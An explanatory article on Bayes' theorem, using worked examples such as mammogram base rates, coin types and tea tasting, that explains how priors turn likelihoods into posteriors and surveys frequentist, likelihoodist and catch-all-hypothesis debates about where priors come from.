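# How a prior turns a likelihood into a posterior, and why people assume equal priors

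## How does Bayes' theorem turn the probability of data into the probability of a hypothesis?

Bayes' theorem is a rule of probability theory for calculating how probable a claim is given an observation. It is central to statistics, the theory of knowledge and inductive logic, and doctors can use it to interpret test results. The theorem relates the probability of an observation if a claim is true to the probability of the claim once someone has made the observation. These two probabilities sound similar but can have very different values.

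Both are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another holds. The usual notation is P(A|B), read "the probability of A given B", with the supposition to the right of the bar. For a population it is simply a share of a group: of all the Bs, what fraction are also As? The definition puts this as a division, which makes sense as long as P(B) is above zero:

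P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the definition with American deaths in the year 2000. About 16.6 million Americans were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of them died that year. So the probability that a randomly chosen American died, given that he or she was 75 or older, was 8.2%. There were 2.4 million deaths at all ages, so the probability that a randomly chosen American was 75 or older, given that he or she died that year, was 57%. The two probabilities differ because the first divides the 1.36 million deaths by the number of Americans 75 or older, while the second divides them by the total number of deaths.

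### The terms, and a medical example

Suppose that 1% of women aged forty who take part in routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of the women who do not. If a woman from this group tests positive, how probable is it that she has cancer? Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, adapted this problem from one by David Eddy. The numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not a guide to present-day screening.

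The hypothesis, H, is the claim whose probability we want, here that the woman has cancer. The data, D, are the observations that bear on it, here a single positive mammogram. The prior probability, or prior, written P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before we take these data into account. Here it is 1%. This prior is a base rate, meaning how common something is in a population, but a prior can also rest on other grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists grounds such as the simplicity of a hypothesis and whether it comes with a reasonable causal mechanism.

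The likelihood is P(D|H), the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. It is 80% for the hypothesis of cancer, and the likelihood for the rival hypothesis of no cancer, P(D|not H), is 9.6%. The woman wants to know the posterior probability, P(H|D), which is the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Statisticians call the step from prior to posterior "updating".

The term "likelihood" is misleading because in ordinary English it means probability, so a reader can easily take "the likelihood of cancer" to mean the probability of cancer. Orloff and Bloom (2014), in their MIT course notes *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors*, use the word only because everyone else does and would prefer "Bayes' term". *Class 11 in-class problems* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2022), a later problem sheet for the same course, describes the likelihood as "a probability given the hypothesis, not a probability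 of the hypothesis".

### One numerator, two divisors

It helps to turn the percentages into people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 9.6% test positive, which is 95 women to the nearest whole number. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* sorts the women into all four possible groups, and for 1,000 women the groups look like this:

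| | Positive mammogram (D) | Negative mammogram (not D) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (H) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer (not H) | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

The likelihood comes from the top row, where 8 of the 10 women with cancer test positive, so P(D|H) = 8/10 = 80%. The posterior comes from the left-hand column, where 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, so P(H|D) = 8/103, or 7.8%. The two numbers differ because the same 8 women are counted as a share of the 10 with cancer in the first case and of the 103 who test positive in the second. Many people asked for the posterior in this problem answer about 80%.

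In the table, P(H|D) and P(D|H) have the same numerator, so they are equal exactly when their divisors are equal, that is, when as many women test positive as have cancer. In general, the posterior is the likelihood multiplied by P(H)/P(D). Since 10 women have cancer and 103 test positive, this factor is a little under a tenth. In the mortality example it is 2.4 million over 16.6 million, or 0.144, and multiplying the likelihood of 57% by 0.144 gives the posterior of 8.2%.

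### Deriving the theorem

That observation is already most of Bayes' theorem. The general proof needs only the definition of conditional probability, multiplied out in both directions:

P(H and D) = P(D|H) × P(H)

P(H and D) = P(H|D) × P(D)

Each line is a fraction of a fraction. One can start with the 1% of women who have cancer and take the 80% of them who test positive, which makes 0.8% of all women. Or one can start with the 10.3% who test positive and take the 7.8% of them who have cancer. That is also 0.8%, because these are the same women. The two right-hand sides must therefore be equal, and dividing both by P(D) leaves the theorem:

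P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

*Derivation of Bayes Theorem* (Grogan-Kaylor, 2025) follows the same steps and uses the standard names for the parts. P(H and D) is a joint probability, the share of the whole population in one cell of the table. P(H) and P(D) are called marginal probabilities because they are the totals in the table's margins.

For the mammogram the problem supplies P(H) and P(D|H) but not P(D), the overall probability of a positive result, which also goes by the name of the evidence term. One gets it by adding up the two ways in which a positive result can come about:

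P(D) = P(D|H) × P(H) + P(D|not H) × P(not H)

P(D) = 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99 = 0.008 + 0.09504 = 0.10304

Then P(H|D) = 0.008 / 0.10304 = 0.078, the same 7.8% as before. The positive result raises the probability of cancer nearly eightfold, but the woman is still much more likely to be healthy than to have cancer.

The calculation is easier with counts, because it is just 8 divided by 8 + 95, with no decimals. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) compares the two calculations for an infection that 10% of people have. The test detects 60% of infected people and gives a false positive for 20% of the rest. In probabilities, the posterior is 0.1 × 0.6 divided by the sum of 0.1 × 0.6 and 0.9 × 0.2. In counts, 100 people yield 6 true positives and 18 false positives, so the posterior is 6 out of 24, or 25%.

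The short version doesn't multiply by the 10% prior because the counts already include it. There are only 6 true positives because only 10 of the 100 people have the infection. This works only if the infected and healthy groups are in the same proportion as in the population. If a researcher recruits 100 infected people and 100 healthy ones, the number of positive results in each group will reflect that recruitment, and dividing the true positives by all the positives will not give the posterior for someone from the general population.

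### Why likelihoods need not sum to one

The posteriors for cancer and no cancer, 7.8% and 92.2%, sum to 100% because every woman with a positive mammogram either has cancer or does not. The posteriors for any list of hypotheses sum to 100% if exactly one of the hypotheses is true. Likelihoods need not sum to 100%, and the two here, 80% and 9.6%, sum to 89.6%.

The 80% and the 9.6% don't have to sum to 100% because they are shares of different groups. Of the women with cancer, 80% test positive and the other 20% test negative. Of the healthy women, 9.6% test positive and the other 90.4% test negative. The results must sum to 100% within each group, but how a test behaves for the sick doesn't determine how it behaves for the healthy. Yudkowsky's essay includes an invented test that is positive for 30% of cancer patients and 92% of healthy people. Such a test would be strange but possible,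 and its likelihoods sum to 122%.

Orloff and Bloom give a good example with three hypotheses. A drawer holds five coins. Two are type A, which lands heads with probability 0.5, two are type B, with probability 0.6, and one is type C, with probability 0.9. Someone takes a coin at random, tosses it once and gets heads. Which type is it?

| Coin type | Prior | Likelihood of heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
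|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Total | 1 | no meaningful total | 0.62 | 1 |

The likelihoods for heads sum to 2. The likelihoods for tails are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 1 only by coincidence. The posteriors sum to 1 for either result because the last step divides each product by the total of all the products (0.62 for heads). Type C has the highest likelihood for heads, but type B is the most probable after heads because the drawer holds twice as many coins of type B as of type C.

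A hypothesis that is certainly true can also have a small likelihood. In a problem from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone picks at random from five dice, with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides, rolls the die and reports a 13. The 20-sided die has a likelihood of 1/20 and the others have a likelihood of zero, so the likelihoods sum to 0.05. The posterior probability of the 20-sided die is still 1, because no other die could have produced a 13.

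The same contrast holds when the hypotheses form a continuous range. A column from the Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment with eleven possible results, such as the number of successes in ten trials, where each trial succeeds with probability p. The probabilities of the eleven results sum to 1 for any fixed p. If the result is fixed instead, the likelihood is a curve over all values of p from 0 to 1, and the area under it is 1/11, whatever the result. Reading this curve as a probability distribution over p repeats the mistake of the 13, though it is harder to notice here.

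### The odds form

Bayes' theorem can also be written in terms of odds, which removes P(D) and is usually better for mental arithmetic. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 99, and odds of 7 to 5 in favor are equivalent to a probability of 7/12.

Write Bayes' theorem once for H and once for not H, and divide one equation by the other. Both contain the same P(D), which cancels:

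P(H|D) / P(not H|D) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(D|H) / P(D|not H)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a positive medical test, this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For the mammogram it is 0.80/0.096, or about 8.33, so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 8.33 to 99, roughly 1 to 12. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts these odds to a probability of 8.33/(8.33 + 99), or about 7.8%, as before.

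This form separates the effect of the test from the woman's prior odds. A positive mammogram multiplies the odds by 8.3 for anyone to whom the 80% and 9.6% rates apply, whether her prior odds were 1 to 99 or 1 to 1. Multiplying the probability by 8.3 instead gives a similar result when probabilities are small, but it would turn a prior of 50% into more than 400%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.904, or about 0.22, and lowers the probability of cancer from 1% to about 0.2%, which agrees with the 2 women in 897 in the table.

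With more than two hypotheses, the same rule applies to each pair. In the coin example, the prior odds of type C against type B are 1 to 2. A toss of heads has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so after one heads the odds are 1.5 to 2 and type B is still more probable than type C. A second heads from the same coin multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, which makes them 2.25 to 2, so type C is now more probable than type B.

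We can multiply again here because, for a given type of coin, the result of the first toss doesn't affect the probabilities for the second. Repeated medical tests often don't meet that condition. If the errors of two mammograms were independent, two positive results would raise the woman's odds from 1:99 to about 69:99, a probability of 41%. But whatever caused one false positive in a healthy woman's breast tissue may well cause another, in which case the second positive result multiplies the odds by much less than 8.3.

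## Why can the data not give the answer without a prior?

A positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.3. The likelihoods, 80% and 9.6%, determine only that factor, so a woman's odds after the test also depend on her odds before it. The table below keeps the test the same and changes only the prior.

| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after a positive result | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 8.3 to 999 | 0.8% |
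| 1% | 1 to 99 | 8.3 to 99 | 7.8% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 8.3 to 9 | 48% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 | 89% |

You can also work backward from any posterior by converting it to odds and dividing by 8.3, which gives the prior odds that lead to it. A posterior of 50% requires a prior of 10.7%, and a posterior of 99% requires a prior of 92%. Every posterior strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same two likelihoods under some prior, so you cannot rule any of them out from the likelihoods alone.

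Data can rule out a hypothesis regardless of its prior only if their likelihood under it is zero. A roll of 13 rules out a six-sided die, however probable that die was beforehand. Most evidence is weaker. Healthy women sometimes test positive for cancer, and women with cancer sometimes test negative, so neither result rules out either possibility.

### Attempts to do without a prior

Much of twentieth-century statistics grew out of dissatisfaction with this dependence on a prior. Neyman and Pearson (1928), in *On the use and interpretation of certain test criteria*, objected that Bayes' theorem needs a prior, which the problem supplies only in exceptional cases. They called it arbitrary to assume that all hypotheses have the same prior. According to the encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of*, their contemporary Ronald Fisher accepted the reasoning of Bayes and Laplace only where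 observed frequencies supply the prior, and intended significance tests and maximum likelihood as substitutes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) gives an example adapted from Fisher. A student claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and gets five cups out of five right. Someone who was guessing would do this with probability 1/32, or about 3%. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so a significance test rejects the hypothesis that she was guessing.

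The 3% is the probability of the data if she was guessing. To get the probability that she was guessing, we also need to know how common the talent is. Suppose a talented student gets each cup right with probability 3/4. If a third of students are talented, five correct answers raise the probability that this one is talented to 79%. If only one student in a hundred is, they raise it to 7%.

A small likelihood does not necessarily count against a hypothesis. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze, 2022) gives the example of two people who share a gene variant that only one person in 10,000 carries. The probability that both carry it is about 1 in 20,000 if they are siblings, but 1 in 100 million if they are unrelated. The shared variant is therefore strong evidence that they are siblings, even though it is improbable under that hypothesis.

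Maximum likelihood avoids that mistake by comparing hypotheses and choosing the one under which the data are most probable. For the student, that is the hypothesis that she is right 100% of the time, which few people would believe after five cups.

Fisher also tried to get probabilities for hypotheses from the data with his fiducial argument. Suppose someone measures a metal part 100 times, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the average is 50.0 mm. The error of such an average has a standard deviation of 0.1 mm whatever the true length is, so the average falls within about 0.2 mm of the true length in 95% of cases. Fisher concluded that, given an average of 50.0 mm, the true length lies between 49.8 and 50.2 mm with probability 95%.

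The last step assumes, without stating a prior, that the observed average carries no information about the size of its error. If the part came from a batch in which nearly every part is very close to 49.8 mm long, an average of 50.0 mm would suggest an error of about 0.2 mm. In this example, the fiducial answer is the same as the posterior from a uniform prior over all lengths.

The assumption is easier to see with a yes-or-no question, although Fisher's argument was for continuous quantities. Tokhadze describes a test for a skin disease that gives the correct result for 95% of people who have the disease and 95% of people who don't. Concluding from this that a particular positive result is right with probability 95% assumes that half of the people tested have the disease. If one person in 10,000 has it, the posterior probability of disease after a positive result is 0.2%. Philosophers and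 statisticians still dispute the fiducial argument, but generally agree that it works only for a limited class of problems.

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson gave up on assigning probabilities to hypotheses. They doubted that any test based on probability theory could by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep us from being wrong too often in the long run.

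The rule "diagnose cancer whenever the mammogram is positive" is wrong for 9.6% of healthy women and 20% of women with cancer. Over a long series of women, it will therefore be wrong at most 20% of the time whatever the base rate, so this guarantee needs no prior. But with a base rate of 1%, 103 of every thousand women test positive, and the rule is wrong for 95 of them. The guarantee covers everyone who takes the test, but a woman with a positive result wants to know how often the rule is wrong among women who test positive, which depends on the base rate.

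A 95% confidence interval has the same limitation. The procedure for calculating it from the data gives an interval that contains the true value in 95% of repetitions, but 95% is not the probability that the true value lies in the interval from one particular experiment.

These methods also need decisions that the data don't supply, such as how to trade one kind of error against the other. Neyman and Pearson left that decision to the investigator. They compared it to deciding how many judges' votes should be enough to convict a prisoner, which depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine.

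The result can also depend on when the researcher planned to stop. Suppose a student gets five cups right and then one wrong. One researcher had planned to serve six cups regardless, and another had planned to stop at the first mistake or after six cups. Under the first plan, the results at least this favorable to the student are six correct answers or one mistake in any of the six positions. If the student is guessing, their total probability is 7/64, or 11%. Under the second plan, an earlier mistake would have ended the test, so the only results this favorable are six correct answers or five followed by a mistake, with a total probability of 2/64, or 3%. Only the second researcher can reject guessing at the 5% level, although both saw the same six answers.

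The likelihoods are identical for the two researchers, so Bayes' theorem gives them the same posterior if they start from the same prior. Many people think a researcher's plans should not affect what we conclude from the data. Defenders of the classical methods, such as the philosopher Deborah Mayo, reply that the stopping rule should matter, because ignoring it makes it easier to collect data until a favored result appears.

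### Evidence without belief

A third school, likelihoodism, reports the likelihood ratio without going on to a posterior. Its central principle, Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, is that data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first. A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall developed the approach, which uses the likelihood ratio to measure the strength of that support. By a convention that follows Royall, a ratio of 8 or more is strong evidence. The ratio for a positive mammogram just meets that threshold, so the result is strong evidence of cancer even though the woman probably does not have it.

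Royall distinguished three questions: what the evidence supports, what one should believe, and what one should do. The likelihood ratio is enough to answer only the first. Deciding what to believe also requires a prior, and deciding what to do requires some view of how good or bad the outcomes would be. Tokhadze points out that a doctor can reasonably prescribe a harmless drug after a positive test without knowing the exact prior, but should be much surer of the diagnosis before prescribing a drug that could harm a healthy patient.

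Some likelihoodists are happy to leave belief out of science. Taper and Lele, whom Daniël Lakens quotes in the textbook chapter *Likelihoods*, write that "what we are interested in is what you can show". A commenter on the blog post *Bayes’ rule =/= Bayesian inference* gives a practical argument for this, citing an example from the biologist Joseph Felsenstein in which a space probe looks for little green men on Mars and finds none. A scientist who had put the odds of their existence at 1 to 4 now puts them at 1 to 12, while a colleague who had started at 4 to 1 would end at 4 to 3. Both use the same likelihood ratio of 1/3, so they could publish that instead of their final odds and let readers supply their own priors.

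Readers often don't supply priors, though. Another commenter imagines a news item reporting that the Prime Minister's support for a bill is three times more likely if he is a lizard alien than if he is human. The ratio could be accurate, but the report would still be irresponsible if it left out the very low prior probability that he is a lizard alien.

Gregory Gandenberger thinks likelihoodism fails because of the gap between evidence and belief. His *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (2014) sets out minimal requirements for a good rule about which hypotheses to commit to, and proves that no rule based purely on likelihoods meets them. His *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* concludes that likelihoodism is not a viable alternative for reforming statistics in science.

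Tokhadze replies that likelihoods can guide comparative beliefs, such as the belief that A is more probable than B. Scientists may have no basis for assigning a probability to either hypothesis, yet still judge the two about equally plausible. If the data then favor A by 20 to 1, the scientists can conclude that A is much more probable than B. This seems right, and it usefully lets them assume less. But "about equally plausible" is a judgment about the ratio of the priors, so the reply still uses a prior, though a weaker one.

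Likelihoodism also has trouble with vague hypotheses. We can calculate the probability of five correct answers if the hypothesis is that the student is right 75% of the time. If the hypothesis is only that the student is better than chance, the probability depends on how much weight we give each success rate above 50%, and those weights are themselves priors.

### Where priors come from

Measured frequencies are the easiest priors to defend. Tokhadze cites about 9.2 cases of tuberculosis per 100,000 people in England. If we use this as the prior for a randomly chosen person, a positive result from a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people gives a posterior of about 0.9%. The figure counts new cases in a year, so it only approximates the correct prior, which is the share of people who have the disease at the time of the test. We also have to choose which group's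 frequency to use. The national rate may be a poor prior for a patient who has been coughing for two months or who lives with someone who has tuberculosis.

Calculating a posterior from known frequencies is not distinctively Bayesian. *Bayes' rule =/= Bayesian inference* gives the example of a test that detects 90% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 80% of healthy people, used in a population where 1% are ill. The posterior probability of illness after a positive result is 4.3%, and the post comments, "This answer is not Bayesian or frequentist; it's just correct." Frequentists, who interpret probabilities as long-run frequencies, accept this calculation because every number in it is a share of a population.

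Frequentists and Bayesians disagree about how to treat quantities that don't vary from case to case, such as a test's detection rate. In practice, nobody knows this rate exactly. A frequentist estimates it from a trial, while a Bayesian assigns a prior to every value it might have and updates that prior using the trial. With 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy people in the trial, the post's two analyses both give 4.3%, but with little data they can give different answers.

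The post's example is a normal-looking coin whose owner claims it lands heads 90% of the time. Five tosses give four heads. A 95% confidence interval for the rate of heads runs from 38% to 99%, so the data don't exclude the owner's claim. The post's Bayesian starts with a prior concentrated around 50%, about equivalent to having already seen 30 heads and 30 tails. The posterior puts 95% of its probability between 40% and 64%, so the claim remains very hard to believe. A second Bayesian who saw the same tosses but started with a uniform prior would get a range from 36% to 96%, which includes the owner's 90%, so the two disagree entirely because of their priors.

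A prior can also be an earlier posterior. The probability of cancer after one mammogram is the prior for the next test, and a belief that most coins are fair rests on long experience with coins. One commenter on the post noted that a frequentist could get a similar answer by adding earlier coin tosses to the data. But each earlier posterior also needed a prior, so this cannot explain where the first prior came from.

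Some hypotheses have no relevant frequencies. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Tokhadze quotes, contrasts a tuberculosis diagnosis, where the prior can come from how common the disease is, with a test of general relativity. If God had chosen the true theory by drawing a ball from an urn, the contents of the urn would give us a prior, but nobody thinks this happened. Sober recommends using Bayes' theorem when the priors have empirical support, and otherwise reporting only which hypothesis the evidence favors.

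The other option is to use judgment. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, argues that statistical inference rests on probability alone and that the probabilities are personal. The standard objection is that two scientists with the same data can then reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Strict subjectivists accept such differences as legitimate, but they still expect a prior to take account of known facts, so someone who knows the base rate can't ignore it.

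That defense is weaker when a scientist has no opinion to express. Objective Bayesians therefore look for rules that fix the prior. The simplest rule gives every hypothesis equal probability. Bédard, Fraser and Wong (2007) point out in *Higher Accuracy for Bayesian and Frequentist Inference* that "objective" can refer only to the structure of the statistical model, since such priors do not come from frequencies in the situation under study.

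We can also use a range of priors. If the base rate of cancer is between 0.5% and 2%, the posterior after a positive mammogram is between 4% and 15%. This range is less precise than 7.8%, but it better reflects what we know, and it is enough to show that the woman probably does not have cancer.

### When the prior stops mattering

The most common reply to the objection that priors are subjective is that enough data will overwhelm any reasonable prior. The next table shows the posterior after one, three and six positive mammograms, assuming, unrealistically, that their errors are independent.

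| Prior | One positive | Three positives | Six positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 37% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 7.8% | 85% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 48% | 98.5% | 99.997% |
| 50% | 89% | 99.8% | 99.9997% |

After one positive result the posteriors range from under 1% to 89%, but after six they are all above 99%. The estimates for the coin also get closer together with more data. If it landed heads in 400 of 500 tosses, the Bayesian who expected a fair coin would estimate the rate of heads at 77%, and the one with the uniform prior would estimate it at 80%.

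In the mammogram example, someone who starts at 50% has odds 999 times as high as someone who starts at 0.1%. The ratio is still 999 after six tests, because each test multiplies both odds by the same number. The probabilities converge only because neither can exceed 100%. For most purposes 99.7% and 99.9997% are equivalent, but the chance of being wrong is about 1,000 times as high at 99.7%, which could matter if a mistake would be disastrous.

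*Essays on Learning and Induction* describes a general theorem about convergence. If two Bayesians' priors assign probability zero to the same events, both are certain in advance that shared evidence will bring their posteriors together. The theorem is about what they expect, and it puts no limit on how long convergence takes. The lower a hypothesis's prior, the more evidence it needs to become probable. If the prior probability of cancer were one in a million, it would take seven independent positive mammograms to make cancer more likely than not.

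*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends a "convergentist" Bayesianism, which judges priors partly by whether the posteriors they lead to will approach the truth. On this view, a prior doesn't have to be justified entirely by what someone knew before seeing the data.

Shaffer (2008), in *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology*, is more skeptical of convergence as a defense against subjectivity, because members of real scientific communities often differ in important beliefs. The calculations above assume that everyone agrees on the likelihoods, but people with such differences may not. If one person trusts a laboratory and another believes that it reports positive results mainly when they are false, each new positive report will move their posteriors further apart.

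The posterior can also depend heavily on the prior, even with a lot of data, if the data are not independent. In the extreme case, every repeat mammogram is certain to give the same result as the first. The repeats then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of cancer stays at 7.8%, where it was after the first mammogram, however many repeats there are.

No amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. People can assign a prior of zero without noticing, by leaving a hypothesis out. If the tea-tasting student is right 90% of the time, but a statistician considers only rates of 50% and 75%, more cups will make the statistician increasingly certain of 75%.

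## What does the evidence term do?

The statistician in that example becomes certain of the wrong success rate because of the divisor in Bayes' theorem, P(D). This is the overall probability of the data, calculated by adding up prior times likelihood for only the hypotheses on the statistician's list. Dividing by P(D) makes the posteriors of those hypotheses sum to 1, even if none of them is true.

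The formula for P(D) is the law of total probability. If exactly one of the hypotheses H1, H2, ..., Hn is true, then

P(D) = P(D|H1) × P(H1) + P(D|H2) × P(H2) + ... + P(D|Hn) × P(Hn)

McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, gives an example from an imaginary planet where half the creatures are Gloms, 10% of which wear hula hoops, and half are Fizos, 50% of which do. The probability that a random creature wears one is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. If it does wear one, the probability that it is a Glom is 0.05/0.30, or 17%, and that it is a Fizo, 83%. Dividing the two products, 0.05 and 0.25, by the evidence term, 0.30, keeps their ratio of 1 to 5 and makes them sum to 1.

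The 0.30 is also a forecast that a random creature asked about hula hoops has a 30% chance of saying "yes". A "no" has probability 0.70 and would raise the probability of a Glom to 0.45/0.70, or 64%. Weighted by the probabilities of the two answers, the possible posteriors average 50%, which was the prior. A "no" is more likely, but a "yes" would lower the probability of a Glom by more than a "no" would raise it, so the expected change is zero.

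For a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a coin's rate of heads θ, the sum becomes an integral:

P(D) = ∫ P(D|θ) p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is a prior density, a curve whose area over any range of θ is the prior probability of that range. For the coin that landed heads four times in five tosses, the likelihood is 5θ⁴(1 − θ). Under a uniform prior, p(θ) is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so P(D) is the area under the likelihood curve, which is 5 × (1/5 − 1/6) = 1/6. Dividing the likelihood by 1/6 gives the posterior density, 30θ⁴(1 − θ), which has a total area of 1.

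With many hypotheses or a complicated prior, P(D) can be the hardest part of the calculation. It cancels in the odds form, so comparing two hypotheses doesn't require it. After a "yes", a Fizo is five times as probable as a Glom whatever else lives on the planet, but the 83% depends on what else lives there. Suppose a third of the creatures are Gloms, a third are Fizos and a third belong to a species that always wears hula hoops. A Fizo is still five times as probable as a Glom, but its probability falls to 31%.

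### When the list is incomplete

The British statistician G. A. Barnard raised this problem in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. He argued that scientists can never list every hypothesis that might explain their data. If they have to allow for one that nobody has thought of, they can't calculate P(D), and posteriors lose their main advantage over likelihoods.

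Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that one can always complete the list of hypotheses with "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. He admitted that the probability of the data under it is likely to be vague, but thought the method workable if one honestly believes that "something else" is rather improbable. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Nobody knows, because a hypothesis must be well defined before one can work out the probability of the data under it.

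In the tea-tasting example, suppose the statistician gives "something else" a prior of 1% and splits the remaining 99% equally between guessing and a success rate of 75%. The student then gets all twenty cups right. Considering only the two listed hypotheses, the statistician would be 99.97% sure of the 75% rate, although someone with that rate would get twenty in a row only about three times in a thousand. If "something else" means that the student can see the cups being filled, its likelihood is 1 and its posterior is 86%. If it means that she systematically confuses the two kinds of tea, its likelihood and posterior are both practically zero. Savage's condition is therefore not enough, because a catch-all with a small prior can still make up most of P(D) when the listed hypotheses predict the data badly.

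Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, thought Barnard's objection was irrelevant. In his view, a posterior is conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses suggested so far, and if someone proposes a good new one, we add it. Savage argued similarly about the melting point of californium. Asking for it presumes that it exists, but californium might turn straight into gas or behave like glass. Bayes' theorem can still give a distribution for the melting point on the condition that there is one.

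Barnard objected that such conditional probabilities aren't comparable. Experiments on two pennies might each give a probability of one third that the penny is fair, but with different lists of alternatives. Lindley would bet at 2 to 1 in both cases. Barnard replied that this makes sense only for someone who knows the condition is true, meaning that one of the listed alternatives is correct. Another participant suggested a conditional bet, void if the condition failed, but Barnard said that this was not the aim, because someone who has to act needs to know how probable the hypothesis is, allowing for the possibility that the whole list is wrong.

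In medicine the problem is often mild. "No cancer" is also a catch-all, since it covers every other state a woman's breast tissue could be in, but researchers can measure its likelihood by testing women without cancer and counting the positives, whatever caused them. For a fundamental theory such as general relativity, the corresponding likelihood is largely guesswork, because nobody can sample universes in which the theory is false.

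A new hypothesis also needs a prior. M. S. Bartlett objected to Lindley that the probability of such a hypothesis would be zero one day and above zero the next. Lindley answered that he had kept a small probability, ε, in reserve for other hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describe a similar approach, in which doctors give a newly discovered disease part of the probability they had assigned to all other causes. If disease A had 60%, disease B 30% and all other causes 10%, the new disease might get 4%, leaving 6% for the rest.

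Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, develop this into an "open-minded Bayesianism". They describe the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, and add a second rule for updating when someone proposes a new theory. The rule preserves the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities, so A stays twice as probable as B. This deals well with Bartlett's objection, but it can't make the catch-all's likelihood more precise. If that likelihood could be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior of "something else" after the twenty cups could be anything from 0 to 86%.

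Deborah Mayo, whose blog reprints the exchange, would rather not assign probabilities to theories. If a severe test rules out a deflection of light below a certain size, it also rules out every theory that predicts one that small, including theories nobody has thought of. A commenter, Michael Lew, replies that the calculation behind such a test also assumes a statistical model, so it is irrelevant if the model is. Mayo's approach avoids the catch-all, but only by not asking how probable the theory is.

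### Likelihoods that contain a prior

"The woman does not have cancer" is a composite hypothesis, like "the student is better than chance", because it covers several possibilities. Its likelihood is the average of their likelihoods, weighted by how common each possibility is among women without cancer. This is the law of total probability again, applied within one hypothesis, with the weights as priors.

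Suppose that 10% of cancer-free women have benign cysts, which produce a positive mammogram 60% of the time, and that the other 90% test positive 4% of the time. (Psychologists have given people a similar explanation for false positives in experiments.) The false positive rate is then

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.06 + 0.036 = 0.096

This is the 9.6% in the original problem. Now suppose that cysts are twice as common in another town, and nothing else differs:

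0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.12 + 0.032 = 0.152

With the same 1% prior for cancer, the posterior after a positive mammogram is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.152 × 0.99), which is about 5.0% instead of 7.8%. The machine is the same and works as before for each kind of woman. The false positive rate is higher only because the mix of women is different.

This weakens the likelihoodist's case for publishing a likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own priors. The ratio for a positive mammogram is 8.3 in the first town and 5.3 in the second, so by the usual convention the same result is strong evidence of cancer only in the first. A reader who applies the published 8.3 in the second town uses the first town's prior for cysts, probably without knowing it.

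### An example with aliens

In a post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger dynomight describes a case in which this kind of hidden prior leads to a strange conclusion. Dynomight starts with a 50% prior that there are aliens on Earth. The evidence is grainy videos and pilots' reports of objects flying in physically impossible ways. This seems hard to explain without aliens, but if aliens were here, it would also be hard to explain why nobody ever gets a clear picture. Dynomight judges the two likelihoods about equal, so the posterior is still 50%, which even dynomight finds absurd.

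The post then divides each hypothesis in two and assigns new numbers:

| Possibility | Prior | Likelihood of the evidence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people rarely imagine evidence | 41% | about 0 | about 0 |
| No aliens, and people often imagine evidence | 9% | some value L | 90% |
| Aliens that leave obvious evidence | 49% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Aliens that allow only grainy videos | 1% | the same value L | 10% |

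The prior for aliens is still 50%, but the posterior is now 10% because the two models have different likelihoods. In the second model, the probability of the evidence is 9/50 of L given no aliens and 1/50 of L given aliens, so the evidence favors "no aliens" by 9 to 1. In the first model, this ratio was 1 to 1, which was wrong because it reflected only how well the evidence fits the kind of alien that would produce it, and left out how improbable that kind of alien was.

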